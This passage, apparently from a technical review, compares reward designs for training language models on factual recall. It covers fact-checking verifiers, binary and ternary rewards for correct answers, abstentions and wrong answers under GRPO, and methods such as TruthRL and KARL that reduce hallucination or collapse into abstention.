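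One approach uses a checklist of true facts for each prompt. Li and colleagues removed duplicates and unimportant items from the supported claims, which left about 11 facts per prompt for the 14-billion-parameter model. During training, a fine-tuned 14-billion-parameter verifier marks each fact as consistent with the rollout, contradicted by it or missing from it. The verifier was right on 90% of 81 English test questions and 88% of 147 Chinese ones.

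The other resource is a fine-tuned copy of the base model, which covers claims that aren't on the checklist. Li and colleagues trained it on the supported and refuted claims to estimate, without documents, how likely a claim is to be true. Refuted claims were scarce, so they included each one three times and used only enough supported claims for a ratio of two to one. The 14-billion-parameter version reached 83.5% accuracy on a balanced test set. The base model had already reached 81.0% when prompted with a few examples, so much of this ability predated the fine-tuning.

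That accuracy can still produce many false alarms when false claims are rare. In the data for the 14-billion-parameter model, Wikipedia supported about 21 claims for every one it contradicted, so 1,000 claims would include about 46 false ones. If the model is equally accurate on true and false claims, it would flag 38 of the false claims and 157 of the true ones, so four out of five flagged claims would be true. The reward averages the model's scores over all the claims in an answer, which reduces the effect of these mistakes but doesn't eliminate it.

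The truthfulness model can also inherit errors from the base model. If a false belief from pre-training survives the fine-tuning, the truthfulness model would reward the policy for repeating it. The Wikipedia labels correct some of these beliefs, but only for claims that appeared in the samples and that Wikipedia can confirm or refute. The checklist also leaves out any fact that the base model failed to mention in eight attempts.

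In exchange, each training step took 212 seconds instead of the 1,141 needed with FActScore, because computing the rewards took 127 seconds instead of 1,056. The preparation took about 20 hours on four H100s, so at a saving of 929 seconds per step, the total elapsed time is shorter after about 78 steps. Li and colleagues describe the checklists and models as reusable across runs and model sizes, but they built separate ones for their 7-, 14- and 32-billion-parameter models. This makes sense for a method based on what a particular model knows.

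### How the checker changes the trained model

A less accurate checker can still train a better model. Li and colleagues trained the same 14-billion-parameter base model separately with FActScore and KLCF as the reward. Factual precision on FActScore's biography test rose from 46.8% to 54.8% with FActScore and to 61.2% with KLCF. The comparison somewhat favours KLCF, because its training labels and the test scores came from the same copy of Wikipedia and the same 72-billion-parameter model. KLCF also rewards coverage, so the checker wasn't the only difference between the two runs.

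Tong Chen and colleagues found a similar pattern with Qwen3-8B. Training with VeriScore cut the long-form hallucination rate from 61.9% to 40.6%, and training with the contradiction check cut it to 37.5%. General usefulness differed more, with the model's AlpacaEval win rate falling from 54.7% to 42.2% with VeriScore but only to 53.9% with the contradiction check. Here too the rewards differed in form, since VeriScore gave partial credit and the contradiction check didn't.

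Under GRPO, a checker error does no harm if it lowers every reward in a group by the same amount. Errors that depend on how a rollout is written do more damage, because they change which rollouts training reinforces. For example, if a checker accepts vague claims more readily than specific ones, the policy will learn to write vague claims.

### Choosing a checker

The choice depends mostly on the length of the answers, and then on how well existing documents cover the subject and how much computing power is available:

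| Answers | Subject and budget | Checker |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice, dates, numbers | Any | String matching, with a judge for answers that fail to match |
| Other short answers | Reliable reference answers | Judge model with the reference |
| Long answers | Well covered on the web, about 8 GPUs for checking | Contradiction check against stored documents |
| Long answers | Well covered by Wikipedia, several runs or more than about 80 steps | Checklist and truthfulness model |
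| Long answers | Recent events or obscure subjects, dozens of GPUs and a search budget | Parallel claim-by-claim checking |

For a specialised field such as medicine, a collection of the field's own literature should replace Wikipedia or the open web.

A fact checker's published accuracy is a poor guide to its accuracy on a new subject. Claude Opus 4.8 without search accepted 42% of the unsupported claims in one of the two test sets Zheng and colleagues used and 69% in the other. Having people check about 100 of the policy's own answers before training is therefore worthwhile, and would cost around $400 at the estimate above. They should count the false claims the checker accepted separately from the true claims it rejected, because accepting false claims rewards the policy for inventing facts, while rejecting true ones teaches it to leave out things it knows.

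## Rewarding correct answers alone

The simplest recall reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. It improves recall, but "I don't know" and an invented answer both receive 0, so training tends to replace abstentions with guesses.

### The gain in recall

In *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, Ma and Hewitt (2026) used a similar reward to train GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model with 20 billion parameters, on TriviaQA questions without documents. An answer scored 1 if it matched the reference exactly, 0.5 if it contained the reference among other words, and 0 otherwise. The score dropped by 0.1 if the model left out the tags around its final answer. At each training step, the model produced 8 rollouts for each of 32 questions, and Ma and Hewitt tested it after 1,240 steps.

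Exact match, the stricter of two scores, requires the whole answer to equal a reference answer. For the looser score, a second model picks out the one answer that the response commits to, and that answer counts as correct if it contains the reference.

| Test | Exact match, before → after | Looser score, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 36.5% → 63.6% | 60.1% → 70.0% |
| Natural Questions | 6.0% → 18.2% | 30.7% → 34.9% |
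| HotpotQA | 7.5% → 17.0% | 25.5% → 27.6% |
| SimpleQA | 1.8% → 3.3% | 3.5% → 4.1% |

Much of the exact-match gain came from the form of the answers. Before training, the model often gave the right name inside a longer phrase, and its exact-match score on TriviaQA was 24 points below its score under looser matching. After training, the gap was 6 points. The looser score is therefore the better guide to recall. It rose by 10 points on the kind of question used in training and by 2 to 4 points on Natural Questions and HotpotQA. The 0.6-point rise on SimpleQA was too small to rule out chance. SimpleQA's questions are obscure, so the model may never have stored many of the answers.

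When Ma and Hewitt instead used supervised fine-tuning to train the original model on its own correct responses, the looser TriviaQA score rose to 63.8%, a little over a third as much as it rose with reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning on answers without reasoning lowered exact match from the original model's level to about 21%.

It is less clear what the model learned. Its reasoning traces on TriviaQA grew only from 94 to 107 tokens on average, and often the right answer just appeared earlier. Ma and Hewitt remark that the model sometimes seems to guess better. In one trace, about a dam, it considered Mexico, Venezuela, Vietnam and Colombia before correctly answering Mexico. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) studies the same kind of reward with reasoning switched off, so any improvement comes mainly from recall rather than from the text before the answer.

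Ma and Hewitt's trained model still failed on 30% of TriviaQA questions. They did not count abstentions, so their scores don't show whether the model gave more or fewer wrong answers than before training.

### Why a guess beats an abstention

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, explain why a developer should expect more guessing. If an answer has probability p of being right, guessing earns p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p on average, and abstaining earns 0. Guessing is therefore better whenever p is above zero, even for a birthday picked at random, where p is 1/365. They prove more generally that abstaining is never the best response under any grading that gives 1 to correct answers and 0 to the rest, whatever probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers.

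Kalai and colleagues mainly criticize benchmarks, which matter here because developers use them to choose between models. Of the ten popular benchmarks Kalai and colleagues examined, nine give no credit for abstaining. A later paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA. The older o4-mini answers almost everything and is wrong more than three quarters of the time. GPT-5-mini makes far fewer errors because it often abstains, yet o4-mini has slightly higher accuracy.

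They also tried a simple remedy on four frontier models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Each model answered each question twice and abstained if the two answers disagreed. This reduced wrong answers in every model, but it also reduced correct ones, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the remedy. Developers can therefore encourage guessing through their choice of which model to release, as well as through the training reward.

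The expected-score argument identifies the best strategy under the reward, but it doesn't prove that training will reach it. The GRPO advantages show the direction of each update. The earlier group of four rollouts about Burkina Faso had one correct answer, two abstentions and one wrong answer. Their rewards are now 1, 0, 0 and 0, which give advantages of 1.73, −0.58, −0.58 and −0.58. The update discourages each abstention as strongly as the wrong answer, "Bamako", whereas under the ternary reward the abstentions had an advantage of 0.

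Abstentions and wrong answers both receive the lowest possible reward, so their advantage is never positive. But attempts have a higher average reward than abstentions whenever some of them are correct. Suppose a share *a* of the group abstains and the attempts are right with frequency *q*. The mean reward is (1 − *a*)*q*. Attempts average *q*, which is *aq* above the mean, while abstentions receive zero, which is (1 − *a*)*q* below it. Training on any group with at least one abstention and one correct answer therefore encourages attempting over abstaining. For example, if one rollout in eight guesses correctly and the other seven abstain, each abstention has a normalized advantage of −0.38.

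The drop in abstention probably spreads to questions that the model can't answer. "I don't know" is much the same text whatever the question, whereas a wrong answer usually fits only one, so making abstention less likely on one question should make it less likely on others. When no rollout is correct, every reward is zero, and only a KL penalty could make abstention more likely again.

*The Hallucination Dilemma* (Li and Ng, 2025) offers a more general theory of why a 1-or-0 reward leads to hallucination, based partly on noise in the updates. In a plain policy gradient, with no group average subtracted, only correct samples contribute, so the standard deviation of the update relative to its mean is √((1 − p)/p), where p is the probability of a correct answer. This ratio is 1 for a question the model gets right half the time and 4.4 for one it gets right 5% of the time, so learning is least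 stable on the facts the model recalls least reliably.

They also argue that the policy has to keep its answers varied to find the rewarded ones, and that this variety produces false statements. This seems doubtful in practice. In their survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models*, Hu, Gu and colleagues (2026) report that basic reinforcement learning methods easily lead to a collapse in the variety of answers.

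The last point is more convincing. A model that always gives the same wrong answer never earns a reward, so it gets no signal to change. Under GRPO, penalizing wrong answers doesn't solve this by itself. If all eight sampled answers to a question are wrong, they all get −1, and equal rewards give no signal, whether they are −1 or zero. The penalty can only work on questions where the model sometimes abstains or sometimes answers correctly.

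### The loss of abstention in practice

Song, Shi and Zhao (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, measured this effect in four models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. They trained the models on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems with a correctness reward, and told them in every prompt to reply "I don't know" if they didn't know the answer. They used PPO instead of GRPO, so the effect isn't limited to methods that use group averages.

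They then tested the models on questions that have no answer. Some were mathematics problems with a missing or contradictory condition, and others were factual questions such as where all aliens are located. The models rarely refused such questions before training, and they refused even less often afterwards. On one set of mathematics problems, the refusal rate of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct fell from 30% to 8%. In some cases the rate fell by more than 80%. The drop on factual questions is particularly relevant to recall because it occurred even though the training data contained only mathematics.

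To reverse the effect, Song and colleagues replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable versions, which OpenAI's o3-mini wrote by altering ordinary problems. Only a refusal earned the reward of 1 on those problems, while refusing a solvable problem still earned 0. The table compares refusal rates after ordinary training and after training on the mixture.

| Model | Unanswerable mathematics, written by o3-mini | Unanswerable mathematics, labelled by people | Unanswerable factual questions |
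|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% → 73% | 1% → 81% | 1% → 94% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 2% → 90% | 8% → 85% | 9% → 99% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% → 75% | 0% → 79% | 1% → 70% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% → 1% | 0% → 4% | 16% → 35% |

The three larger models learned to refuse, while the smallest needed a mixture with 30% unanswerable problems. A mixture with 1% had little effect on any of them. The 10% mixture usually lowered accuracy on solvable mathematics by 0 to 5 points, though by up to 10 points on a set of 40 problems. The losses were much larger with the 50% mixture. The average accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B fell from about 55% to 45%, and that of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 36% to 25%.

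These results are strong evidence that abstention depends on whether it is ever rewarded. They are weaker evidence that training on unanswerable mathematics teaches a model to abstain when it lacks an answer that exists, such as an obscure date of birth, because nobody can answer a question like where all aliens are located. Song and colleagues also tested accuracy only on mathematics, so they could not tell whether a model that refused 99% of the unanswerable factual questions would also refuse ordinary ones. A developer who uses this method for recall should also test the model on easy factual questions to check for this.

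The data also need checking. Two of the researchers reviewed a sample of the problems that o3-mini had altered and found that about 13% were faulty. If an altered problem still has a solution, the reward trains the model to refuse a problem it could solve.

### The effect of the reasoning step

Developers mostly use correctness rewards to train models that reason at length, so the reasoning itself could cause some of the extra hallucination. Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning Trap*, tried to separate the effect of reasoning from that of the reward. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO to use software tools, once with a reasoning step before each action and once without. Both runs used the same data, reward and training settings.

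The test used requests that each required one of 296 tools, such as a clock to find the current time in a named village. The model received either no tools or only an irrelevant one. It hallucinated if it invented a tool or misused the irrelevant one instead of saying it could not help.

| Model | Hallucination with no tool | Hallucination with an irrelevant tool | Reward on the training task |
|---|---|---|---|
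| Before training | 34.8% | 54.7% | 0.22 |
| Trained without reasoning | 41.4% | 63.6% | 0.28 |
| Trained with reasoning | 90.2% | 100.0% | 0.45 |

Yin and colleagues conclude that the increase in hallucination is associated with the reasoning step more than with reinforcement learning in general. However, the model that reasoned also learned far more of the task. Its reward rose by 0.23, compared with 0.06 for the other model, so its extra hallucination may partly reflect how thoroughly it had learned to call a tool. Comparing the two models at points in training where their rewards were equal would help settle this.

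Their other tests suggest that neither cause is enough alone. Hallucination also rose when they trained the model only on school mathematics, with no tools in the data, so practice with tools can't explain the whole increase. They then switched Qwen3-8B's reasoning mode on and off without further training. With no tool available, hallucination went from 4.1% to 5.4%, a difference of about four responses, which could easily be chance. With an irrelevant tool, it went from 36.2% to 56.8%.

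Inventing a tool also differs from misremembering a fact. In both cases the model answers when the honest response is to decline, but the size of the effect on recall can't be inferred from the size of the effect on tools.

### Reasoning models against their counterparts

Several groups have compared released reasoning models with similar models that don't reason. Three of them compared DeepSeek-R1, which DeepSeek trained with reinforcement learning, with DeepSeek-V3 and got conflicting results. Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?*, found that R1 was better than V3 on short factual questions. Li and Ng found it worse on three hallucination benchmarks, and Xilun Chen and colleagues found it worse on long answers.

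| Measure | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA, correct answers | 23.8% | 28.5% | Yao and colleagues |
| TriviaQA, correct answers | 76.8% | 79.0% | Yao and colleagues |
| TruthfulQA, truthful answers | 53.0% | 45.2% | Li and Ng |
| HalluQA, truthful answers | 59.1% | 51.1% | Li and Ng |
| HaluEval, choosing the true answer of two | 70.6% | 51.8% | Li and Ng |
| Long answers, factual precision | 55.0% | 44.7% | Xilun Chen and colleagues |
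| Long answers, supported claims | 30.7 | 27.0 | Xilun Chen and colleagues |

These results are compatible, since R1 may recall more facts when a question has one short answer and still make more false statements when it could have said less. Rewarding correctness alone should produce this pattern, but R1 differs from V3 in too many other ways for the table to establish the cause.

In the same tests by Xilun Chen and colleagues, R1's precision was 10 points lower than its counterpart's, and QwQ's was 13 points lower than Qwen2.5-32B's. GPT-4o, acting as judge, still preferred QwQ's answers to Qwen2.5-32B's 68% of the time and R1's to its counterpart's 55% of the time, so a developer who relied on preference scores would have missed the loss of precision.

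Li and Ng compared six pairs of models, and in every pair the reasoning model hallucinated more. But only two of the reasoning models, R1 and QwQ, were trained with large-scale reinforcement learning. The other four were distilled, here by supervised fine-tuning on R1's reasoning traces, so their results are not direct evidence about the effects of a reward. Some of their scores are also suspiciously low. The distilled 7-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 11.6% on HaluEval, where choosing randomly between two answers would score about 50%. False beliefs alone are unlikely to explain a score that far below chance. Part of the shortfall may come from responses that were in the wrong format or cut off before the answer.

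The main evidence on the other side comes from Yao and colleagues, who grouped reasoning models by how they were trained. The four models trained with supervised fine-tuning on reasoning traces, followed by reinforcement learning, all beat their counterparts, by 0.6 to 4.7 points on SimpleQA and 2.2 to 4.0 on TriviaQA. Models that skipped the supervised stage mostly did worse. MiMo-7B-RL-Zero had the largest drop, answering 15.5% of TriviaQA questions correctly, compared with 45.4% for its base model. Distilled models also did worse on average.

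Yao and colleagues conclude that a complete pipeline generally reduces hallucination, but they measured only accuracy. A model that guesses where it used to abstain will get some of those guesses right, so its accuracy and its number of wrong answers can rise together. R1 answered 28.5% of SimpleQA questions correctly. The other 71.5% were either wrong or unanswered, and measuring hallucination requires knowing how many were wrong. Hu and colleagues treat the effect of complete pipelines as unresolved, which seems right.

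The pairs also don't all compare the same thing. The Qwen3-32B pair, for example, is one model with its reasoning switched on and off, so it measures the effect of reasoning, not of training. The results do support the claim that reinforcement learning needn't damage recall, which Ma and Hewitt also found when they trained a model that could already reason. The two largest losses, of 30 and 20 points on TriviaQA, occurred in models that had learned to reason by reinforcement learning alone. Yao and colleagues found that such models often repeat the same flawed idea or give an answer that doesn't match their own reasoning. But a distilled 8-billion-parameter Llama model also lost 16 points on TriviaQA, so large losses can occur without reinforcement learning.

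### Which comparisons isolate the reward

The studies differ in what they changed, and so in what they can show about the reward.

| Comparison | What changed | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| Ma and Hewitt, before and after training | Training with a correctness reward | The gain in recall, but not the change in abstention |
| Song and colleagues, before and after training | Training with a correctness reward | The loss of abstention |
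| Song and colleagues, with and without unanswerable problems | A tenth of the problems, on which refusal earned the reward | The effect of paying for abstention |
| Yin and colleagues, with and without reasoning | The reasoning step, under the same reward | The effect of reasoning on invented tools |
| Li and Ng, Xilun Chen and colleagues, Yao and colleagues | Whole released models, or a reasoning mode | How particular models behave, but not why |

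The mixture experiment comes closest to isolating the reward's effect, but it also changed the problems and used mathematics. A direct test for recall would train the same model on the same factual questions and change only the scores for abstentions and wrong answers. TruthRL and KARL include runs with a binary reward that allow this comparison.

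## Scoring wrong answers and abstentions on short questions

To stop a model from guessing, a developer has to give "I don't know" a higher reward than a wrong answer. The size of that gap determines how sure the model must be before answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining. Wei et al. and Gao et al. both compared such a reward with one for correctness alone. They used the same three scores for correct answers, abstentions and wrong answers, but Gao et al. ended up with far more cautious models than Wei et al.

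### The break-even confidence

Let c, a and w be the rewards for a correct answer, an abstention and a wrong answer. If an answer has probability p of being right, giving it earns pc + (1 − p)w on average, while abstaining earns a. Answering therefore pays when

p > (a − w) / (c − w)

| Correct, abstaining, wrong | Break-even confidence |
|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0.1, 0 | 0.1 |
| 1, −0.5, −1 | 0.25 |
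| 1, 0, −1 | 0.5 |
| 1, 0.5, 0 | 0.5 |
| 1, 0.5, −1 | 0.75 |
| 1, 0, −3 | 0.75 |
| 1, 0.9, 0 | 0.9 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 1 |

Three-valued rewards with the same break-even confidence have the same effect under standard GRPO. For example, doubling rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0 and then subtracting 1 gives 1, 0 and −1 without changing the advantages. The break-even is therefore the only setting that matters. The easiest way to set it is to score correct answers 1, wrong answers 0, and abstentions at the confidence the application requires. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026), which trains models that use a search engine, uses fixed refusal rewards of 0.5 and 0.9 as baselines for its method.

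GRPO applies the same rule within each group, but replaces p with the share of attempts that are right. An abstention gets a positive advantage if that share is below the break-even and a negative one if it is above. In the earlier group about Burkina Faso, one of the two attempts was right, which is the break-even for rewards of 1, 0 and −1, so the abstentions had an advantage of 0. If one of the abstentions had been a wrong answer instead, a third of the attempts would have been right, and the remaining abstention would have had an advantage of 0.30.

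Verifier errors change the break-even point. In the earlier string-matching example, the rule marks only 60% of right answers as correct, so a nominal break-even of 0.5 rises to 0.5 / 0.6, or about 0.83.

The last row of the table applies when a verifier checks only for false statements, as does Tong Chen and colleagues' contradiction check (covered under long answers). An abstention contradicts nothing, so an answer never earns more than an abstention, and only the KL penalty and early stopping keep the model answering.

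In the ideal case, the KL penalty preserves the ratio of correct answers to abstentions. The policy that maximizes reward minus the KL penalty multiplies the reference model's probability of each answer by exp(r/β), up to a common constant, where r is the reward and β is the KL coefficient. Correct answers and abstentions have the same reward, so this factor is the same for both. A model that began with 40% correct answers, 10% abstentions and 50% wrong answers to a question would approach 80% correct answers and 20% abstentions. Without the penalty, the reward doesn't determine that ratio.

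### TruthRL and the neutral abstention

Wei and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on CRAG questions, giving it up to 50 web pages per question. They prompted the model to reason step by step and to answer "I don't know" if it was uncertain. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model judged the answers. The ternary reward was 1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. They also tried a binary reward, which gave −1 to both abstentions and wrong answers, and two other abstention rewards.

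| Training | Break-even | Correct | Abstaining | Wrong | Correct minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 48.8% | 7.7% | 43.5% | 5.3 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | – | 50.7% | 0.0% | 49.3% | 1.4 |
| Binary reward | 0 | 60.3% | 0.2% | 39.5% | 20.8 |
| Ternary, abstention −0.5 | 0.25 | 57.7% | 15.4% | 26.9% | 30.8 |
| Ternary, abstention 0 | 0.5 | 56.6% | 24.0% | 19.4% | 37.2 |
| Ternary, abstention 0.5 | 0.75 | 50.5% | 33.7% | 15.8% | 34.7 |

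The binary and neutral ternary rewards differ only in how they score abstentions, so comparing them provides a direct test that earlier studies lacked. The ternary reward halved wrong answers and reduced correct ones by less than 4 points.

The three ternary runs also fit the break-even formula fairly well. Raising the abstention reward from −0.5 to 0 cut wrong answers by 7.5 points and correct ones by only 1.1. Raising it again to 0.5 cut wrong answers by 3.6 points and correct ones by 6.1, so about 63% of the answers lost in this step had been right. The formula predicts a share between 50% and 75%, the break-even points for rewards of 0 and 0.5.

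Wei and colleagues conclude that a neutral abstention reward gives the best balance. However, they score the runs by correct minus wrong answers, which, like the neutral reward, favors answering whenever the chance of being correct is above 0.5. If a wrong answer lost three times as many points as a correct one gained, the three runs would score −23.0, −1.6 and 3.1, and the run with an abstention reward of 0.5 would score highest. It makes more sense to choose the reward based on how harmful an error is in the application than to treat 0 as a generally good value.

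Correct answers rose only when the models had documents. Without them, Llama's correct answers on CRAG fell from 40.1% to 38.7% and its wrong answers from 44.5% to 16.3%. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, correct answers fell from 30.6% to 24.9% and wrong answers from 48.1% to 8.7%. So for recall, TruthRL mainly turned wrong answers into abstentions, but it also lost some correct answers.

The abstentions were well targeted, at least when the model had documents. On a set of CRAG questions that almost no method answered correctly, the ternary model abstained 84.5% of the time, while the binary model was wrong on nearly all of them. The ternary model abstained on only 2.7% of school mathematics problems, and its accuracy on them rose slightly, from 83.0% to 84.6%. Wei and colleagues also trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, and its wrong answers on CRAG fell from 27.1% to 18.2%.

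### Collapse into abstention

Gao and colleagues trained models with the same ternary reward on 19,200 Natural Questions items, without supplying documents. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct abstained on 32.5% of test questions before training and 83.0% afterwards, and the share it answered correctly fell from 23.0% to 11.9%. In runs with a batch size of 64, the Llama model quickly came to abstain on every question.

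Groups without a correct answer cause this. Suppose four rollouts contain one abstention and three wrong answers. Their rewards are 0, −1, −1 and −1, with a mean of −0.75 and a standard deviation of 0.43, so the abstention gets an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong answer gets −0.58. This is the right update for a question the model can't answer. But learning to abstain on one question tends to affect others, so the update also makes the model more likely to abstain on questions it could have answered.

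Gao and colleagues sampled groups of eight answers from both models on Natural Questions and TriviaQA. Among the groups that affect abstention, those with only wrong answers and abstentions were the most common. Early training therefore strongly favours abstaining, and they call the result the "abstention trap". Once every sampled answer is an abstention, all the rewards are equal and there are no correct answers to reinforce. A length penalty can favour abstaining further, because abstentions are short.

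A model also learns to abstain faster than it learns to answer correctly. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model with a reward of 0.1 for abstaining. Its wrong answers on TriviaQA dropped steeply in the first 40 training steps, while most of the rise in correct answers came later.

Lowering the abstention reward weakens the push toward abstaining only in groups that also contain a correct answer. In groups without one, such as the example, the abstention's advantage is still 1.73 when its reward is −0.5 instead of 0, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the change. Without that division, as in Dr. GRPO, the advantage would be 0.75 with a reward of 0 and 0.375 with −0.5.

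### Why the same reward gave different results

The most likely explanation is how often the model's attempts were right when training began. If most attempts are wrong, a model that can't yet tell its right answers from its wrong ones earns more reward by always abstaining than by always answering.

In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) trained two small models on medical exam questions with four options plus "I don't know". They gave a reward of 1 for correct answers and −1 for wrong ones, and varied only the reward for abstaining.

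| Abstention reward | Break-even | Granite 2B: correct, abstaining, wrong | Qwen3 4B: correct, abstaining, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 49%, 0%, 51% | 61%, 0%, 39% |
| −0.25 | 0.375 | 46%, 7%, 46% | 60%, 7%, 33% |
| 0 | 0.5 | 15%, 78%, 6% | 56%, 16%, 27% |
| 0.3 | 0.65 | 0%, 100%, 0% | 48%, 41%, 10% |

Neither model abstained at a break-even of 0.25, which makes sense because a blind guess among four options is right 25% of the time. Before training, 48% of Granite's attempts were right. Its abstention rate jumped from 7% to 78% when the break-even rose past that figure, from 0.375 to 0.5. Qwen's attempts were right 71% of the time, above every break-even in the table, and it never collapsed into abstention. The test set had only about 100 questions, so small differences mean little, but Granite's 71-point jump is far too large to be chance.

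The same pattern appears across the three papers. All six runs below used rewards of 1, 0 and −1, so the break-even was 50%.

| Training run | Attempts right before training | Abstaining, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Jha and colleagues, Qwen3 4B, medical questions | 71% | 7% → 16% |
| Wei and colleagues, Qwen2.5 7B, CRAG with documents | 56% | 13% → 32% |
| Wei and colleagues, Llama 8B, CRAG with documents | 53% | 8% → 24% |
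| Jha and colleagues, Granite 2B, medical questions | 48% | 7% → 78% |
| Gao and colleagues, Llama 8B, Natural Questions | 41% | 6% → 54% |
| Gao and colleagues, Qwen2.5 7B, Natural Questions | 34% | 33% → 83% |

The three models that started above 50% abstained on a third of the questions or fewer after training, and the three that started below 50% abstained on more than half. Some of this difference is correct behaviour, since a model that knows less should abstain more. But Gao and colleagues' Qwen model lost about half of its correct answers, so it did much more than abstain on questions it couldn't answer.

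Other differences probably contributed. Wei and colleagues let the model reason and generate up to 2,048 tokens, while Gao and colleagues asked for a direct answer of at most 64. Reasoning could help a model find an answer or detect that it doesn't have one. Gao and colleagues also counted any response containing a phrase such as "I don't know" as an abstention, which raises the abstention rate by including hedged answers. In one of their examples, the model answered that a chicken population would probably increase but added that it didn't know the exact outcome.

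The learning rate and the KL coefficient can't explain the gap, because they were the same in both papers. Training the same model on the same questions, with and without documents, would be a good test of whether starting accuracy explains it. Until someone runs that test, it is sensible for developers to measure what share of the model's attempts at the training questions are right before training begins. If the share is below the break-even point, they can start with a lower abstention reward or change the mix of questions.

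### A reward that depends on the group

Another solution is to reward abstention only when the model seems unable to answer. Wei and colleagues tried a version of this by sampling 256 responses to each training question in advance and, if none was correct, giving +1 for abstaining on it during training. Correct minus wrong fell from 37.2 to 32.7. They attribute the drop to labels that stay fixed while the model's knowledge changes.

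In KARL, the method Gao and colleagues propose, this judgement is based separately on each group of eight rollouts. If any rollout is correct, correct answers earn 1 and both abstentions and wrong answers earn −1. If none is correct, abstentions earn 1 and wrong answers earn −1. The Burkina Faso group contains a correct answer, so its abstentions would get an advantage of −0.58, the same as under a binary reward.

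This lowers the break-even probability considerably, as long as the model is still answering. Suppose the other seven rollouts all attempt the question and each is right with probability p. An abstention then earns 1 only if all seven are wrong. Considering only a rollout's own reward, answering has the higher expected reward when p > (1 − p)⁷, or above about 0.20. But if the other seven rollouts all abstain, abstaining always earns 1, and answering matches that only if the answer is certain to be right. The group-dependent reward can therefore still favour abstention if the model starts abstaining too early.

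KARL avoids this by training in two stages. In the first, half the data uses the group-dependent reward and the other half uses a binary reward of 1 for correct answers and 0 for everything else. The binary half gives no advantage to abstentions in groups without a correct answer, which removes much of the early pressure to abstain. In the second stage, all the data uses the group-dependent reward, so that the remaining errors can become abstentions. The table shows results on Natural Questions.

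| Training | Llama 8B: correct, abstaining, wrong | Qwen2.5 7B: correct, abstaining, wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.7%, 6.0%, 55.3% | 23.0%, 32.5%, 44.5% |
| Binary reward | 56.3%, 0.0%, 43.7% | 37.0%, 0.0%, 63.0% |
| Ternary reward | 34.9%, 53.6%, 11.5% | 11.9%, 83.0%, 5.1% |
| KARL | 42.7%, 40.6%, 16.7% | 26.3%, 49.5%, 24.2% |

KARL gave more correct answers and fewer wrong ones than the untrained model in both cases. Gao and colleagues report that it also had the best Rely score on every test, but Rely can penalise a model for replacing errors with abstentions. When scored by correct answers minus wrong ones, KARL beat the ternary reward in seven of the eight combinations of model and test set. The exception was Qwen on Natural Questions, where the ternary model scored 6.8 and KARL scored 2.1. KARL answered a third more of the questions there, but fewer than half of the additional answers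 were right.

The binary reward still produced many more correct answers than KARL, with a gap of 13.6 points for Llama. Some of the extra correct answers were presumably low-confidence guesses that KARL's model withholds. Requiring that model to answer every question would show how many.

Changing parts of the method had large effects on Llama. When trained with only the group-dependent reward from the start, it answered 36.0% of Natural Questions correctly and abstained on 50.0%. Without the second stage, it got 50.6% right but 31.4% wrong. Reducing the group from eight rollouts to four lowered the share of correct answers to 32.2%, because small groups often miss a correct answer the model can produce. If the model gets a fact right in 10% of attempts, 57% of groups of eight include at least one correct answer, compared with 34% of groups of four. Increasing the group to sixteen rollouts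 did not improve on the results with eight.

The training questions also need to be hard enough. When KARL used questions that the original model answered correctly about 90% of the time, the trained model almost never learned to abstain and got 51.0% of the test questions wrong. Training on questions that the original model answered correctly about 10% of the time worked nearly as well as training on the ordinary data.

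### Models that never abstain

The opposite of collapse is a model that abstains so rarely that training has no abstentions to reinforce. When Gao and colleagues used only the binary reward in KARL's first stage, abstentions disappeared and the second stage couldn't bring them back.

Jha and colleagues encountered this problem with competition mathematics. Granite abstained on 0.03% of problems before training, so only about one in 400 groups of eight rollouts would contain an abstention. Reinforcement learning with an abstention reward of −0.25 raised correct answers from 46% to 66%, but the model still never abstained. They then added a round of supervised fine-tuning in which "I don't know" replaced a random 30% of the reference answers. After reinforcement learning with an abstention reward of −0.5, this model abstained on 39% of problems and was wrong on 26%, but it was right on only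 35%, compared with 66% for the earlier model.

An instruction in the prompt is an easier way to get the first abstentions, but it may need to stay there after training. Wang and colleagues included an instruction to say "I don't know" in half of the training prompts. When they removed the instruction from the test prompts, the model stopped recognising unanswerable questions altogether. They recommend putting the instruction in the system prompt, the text that a developer places before every conversation.

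With the instruction in place, a developer can start with a small abstention reward and still get a large reduction in wrong answers. In Wang and colleagues' main runs, correct answers earned 1, abstentions 0.1 and wrong answers 0, so the break-even was only 0.1. MiMo-7B's wrong answers on TriviaQA fell from 61.5% to 27.9%, while its correct answers rose from 36.5% to 45.9%. On SimpleQA, where it could answer almost none of the questions, wrong answers fell from 51.1% to 14.2%. The abstention reward wasn't the only cause, because a quarter of the mathematics problems in the training data had no answer, and the same runs trained the model on long answers.

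### Rewards for stated confidence

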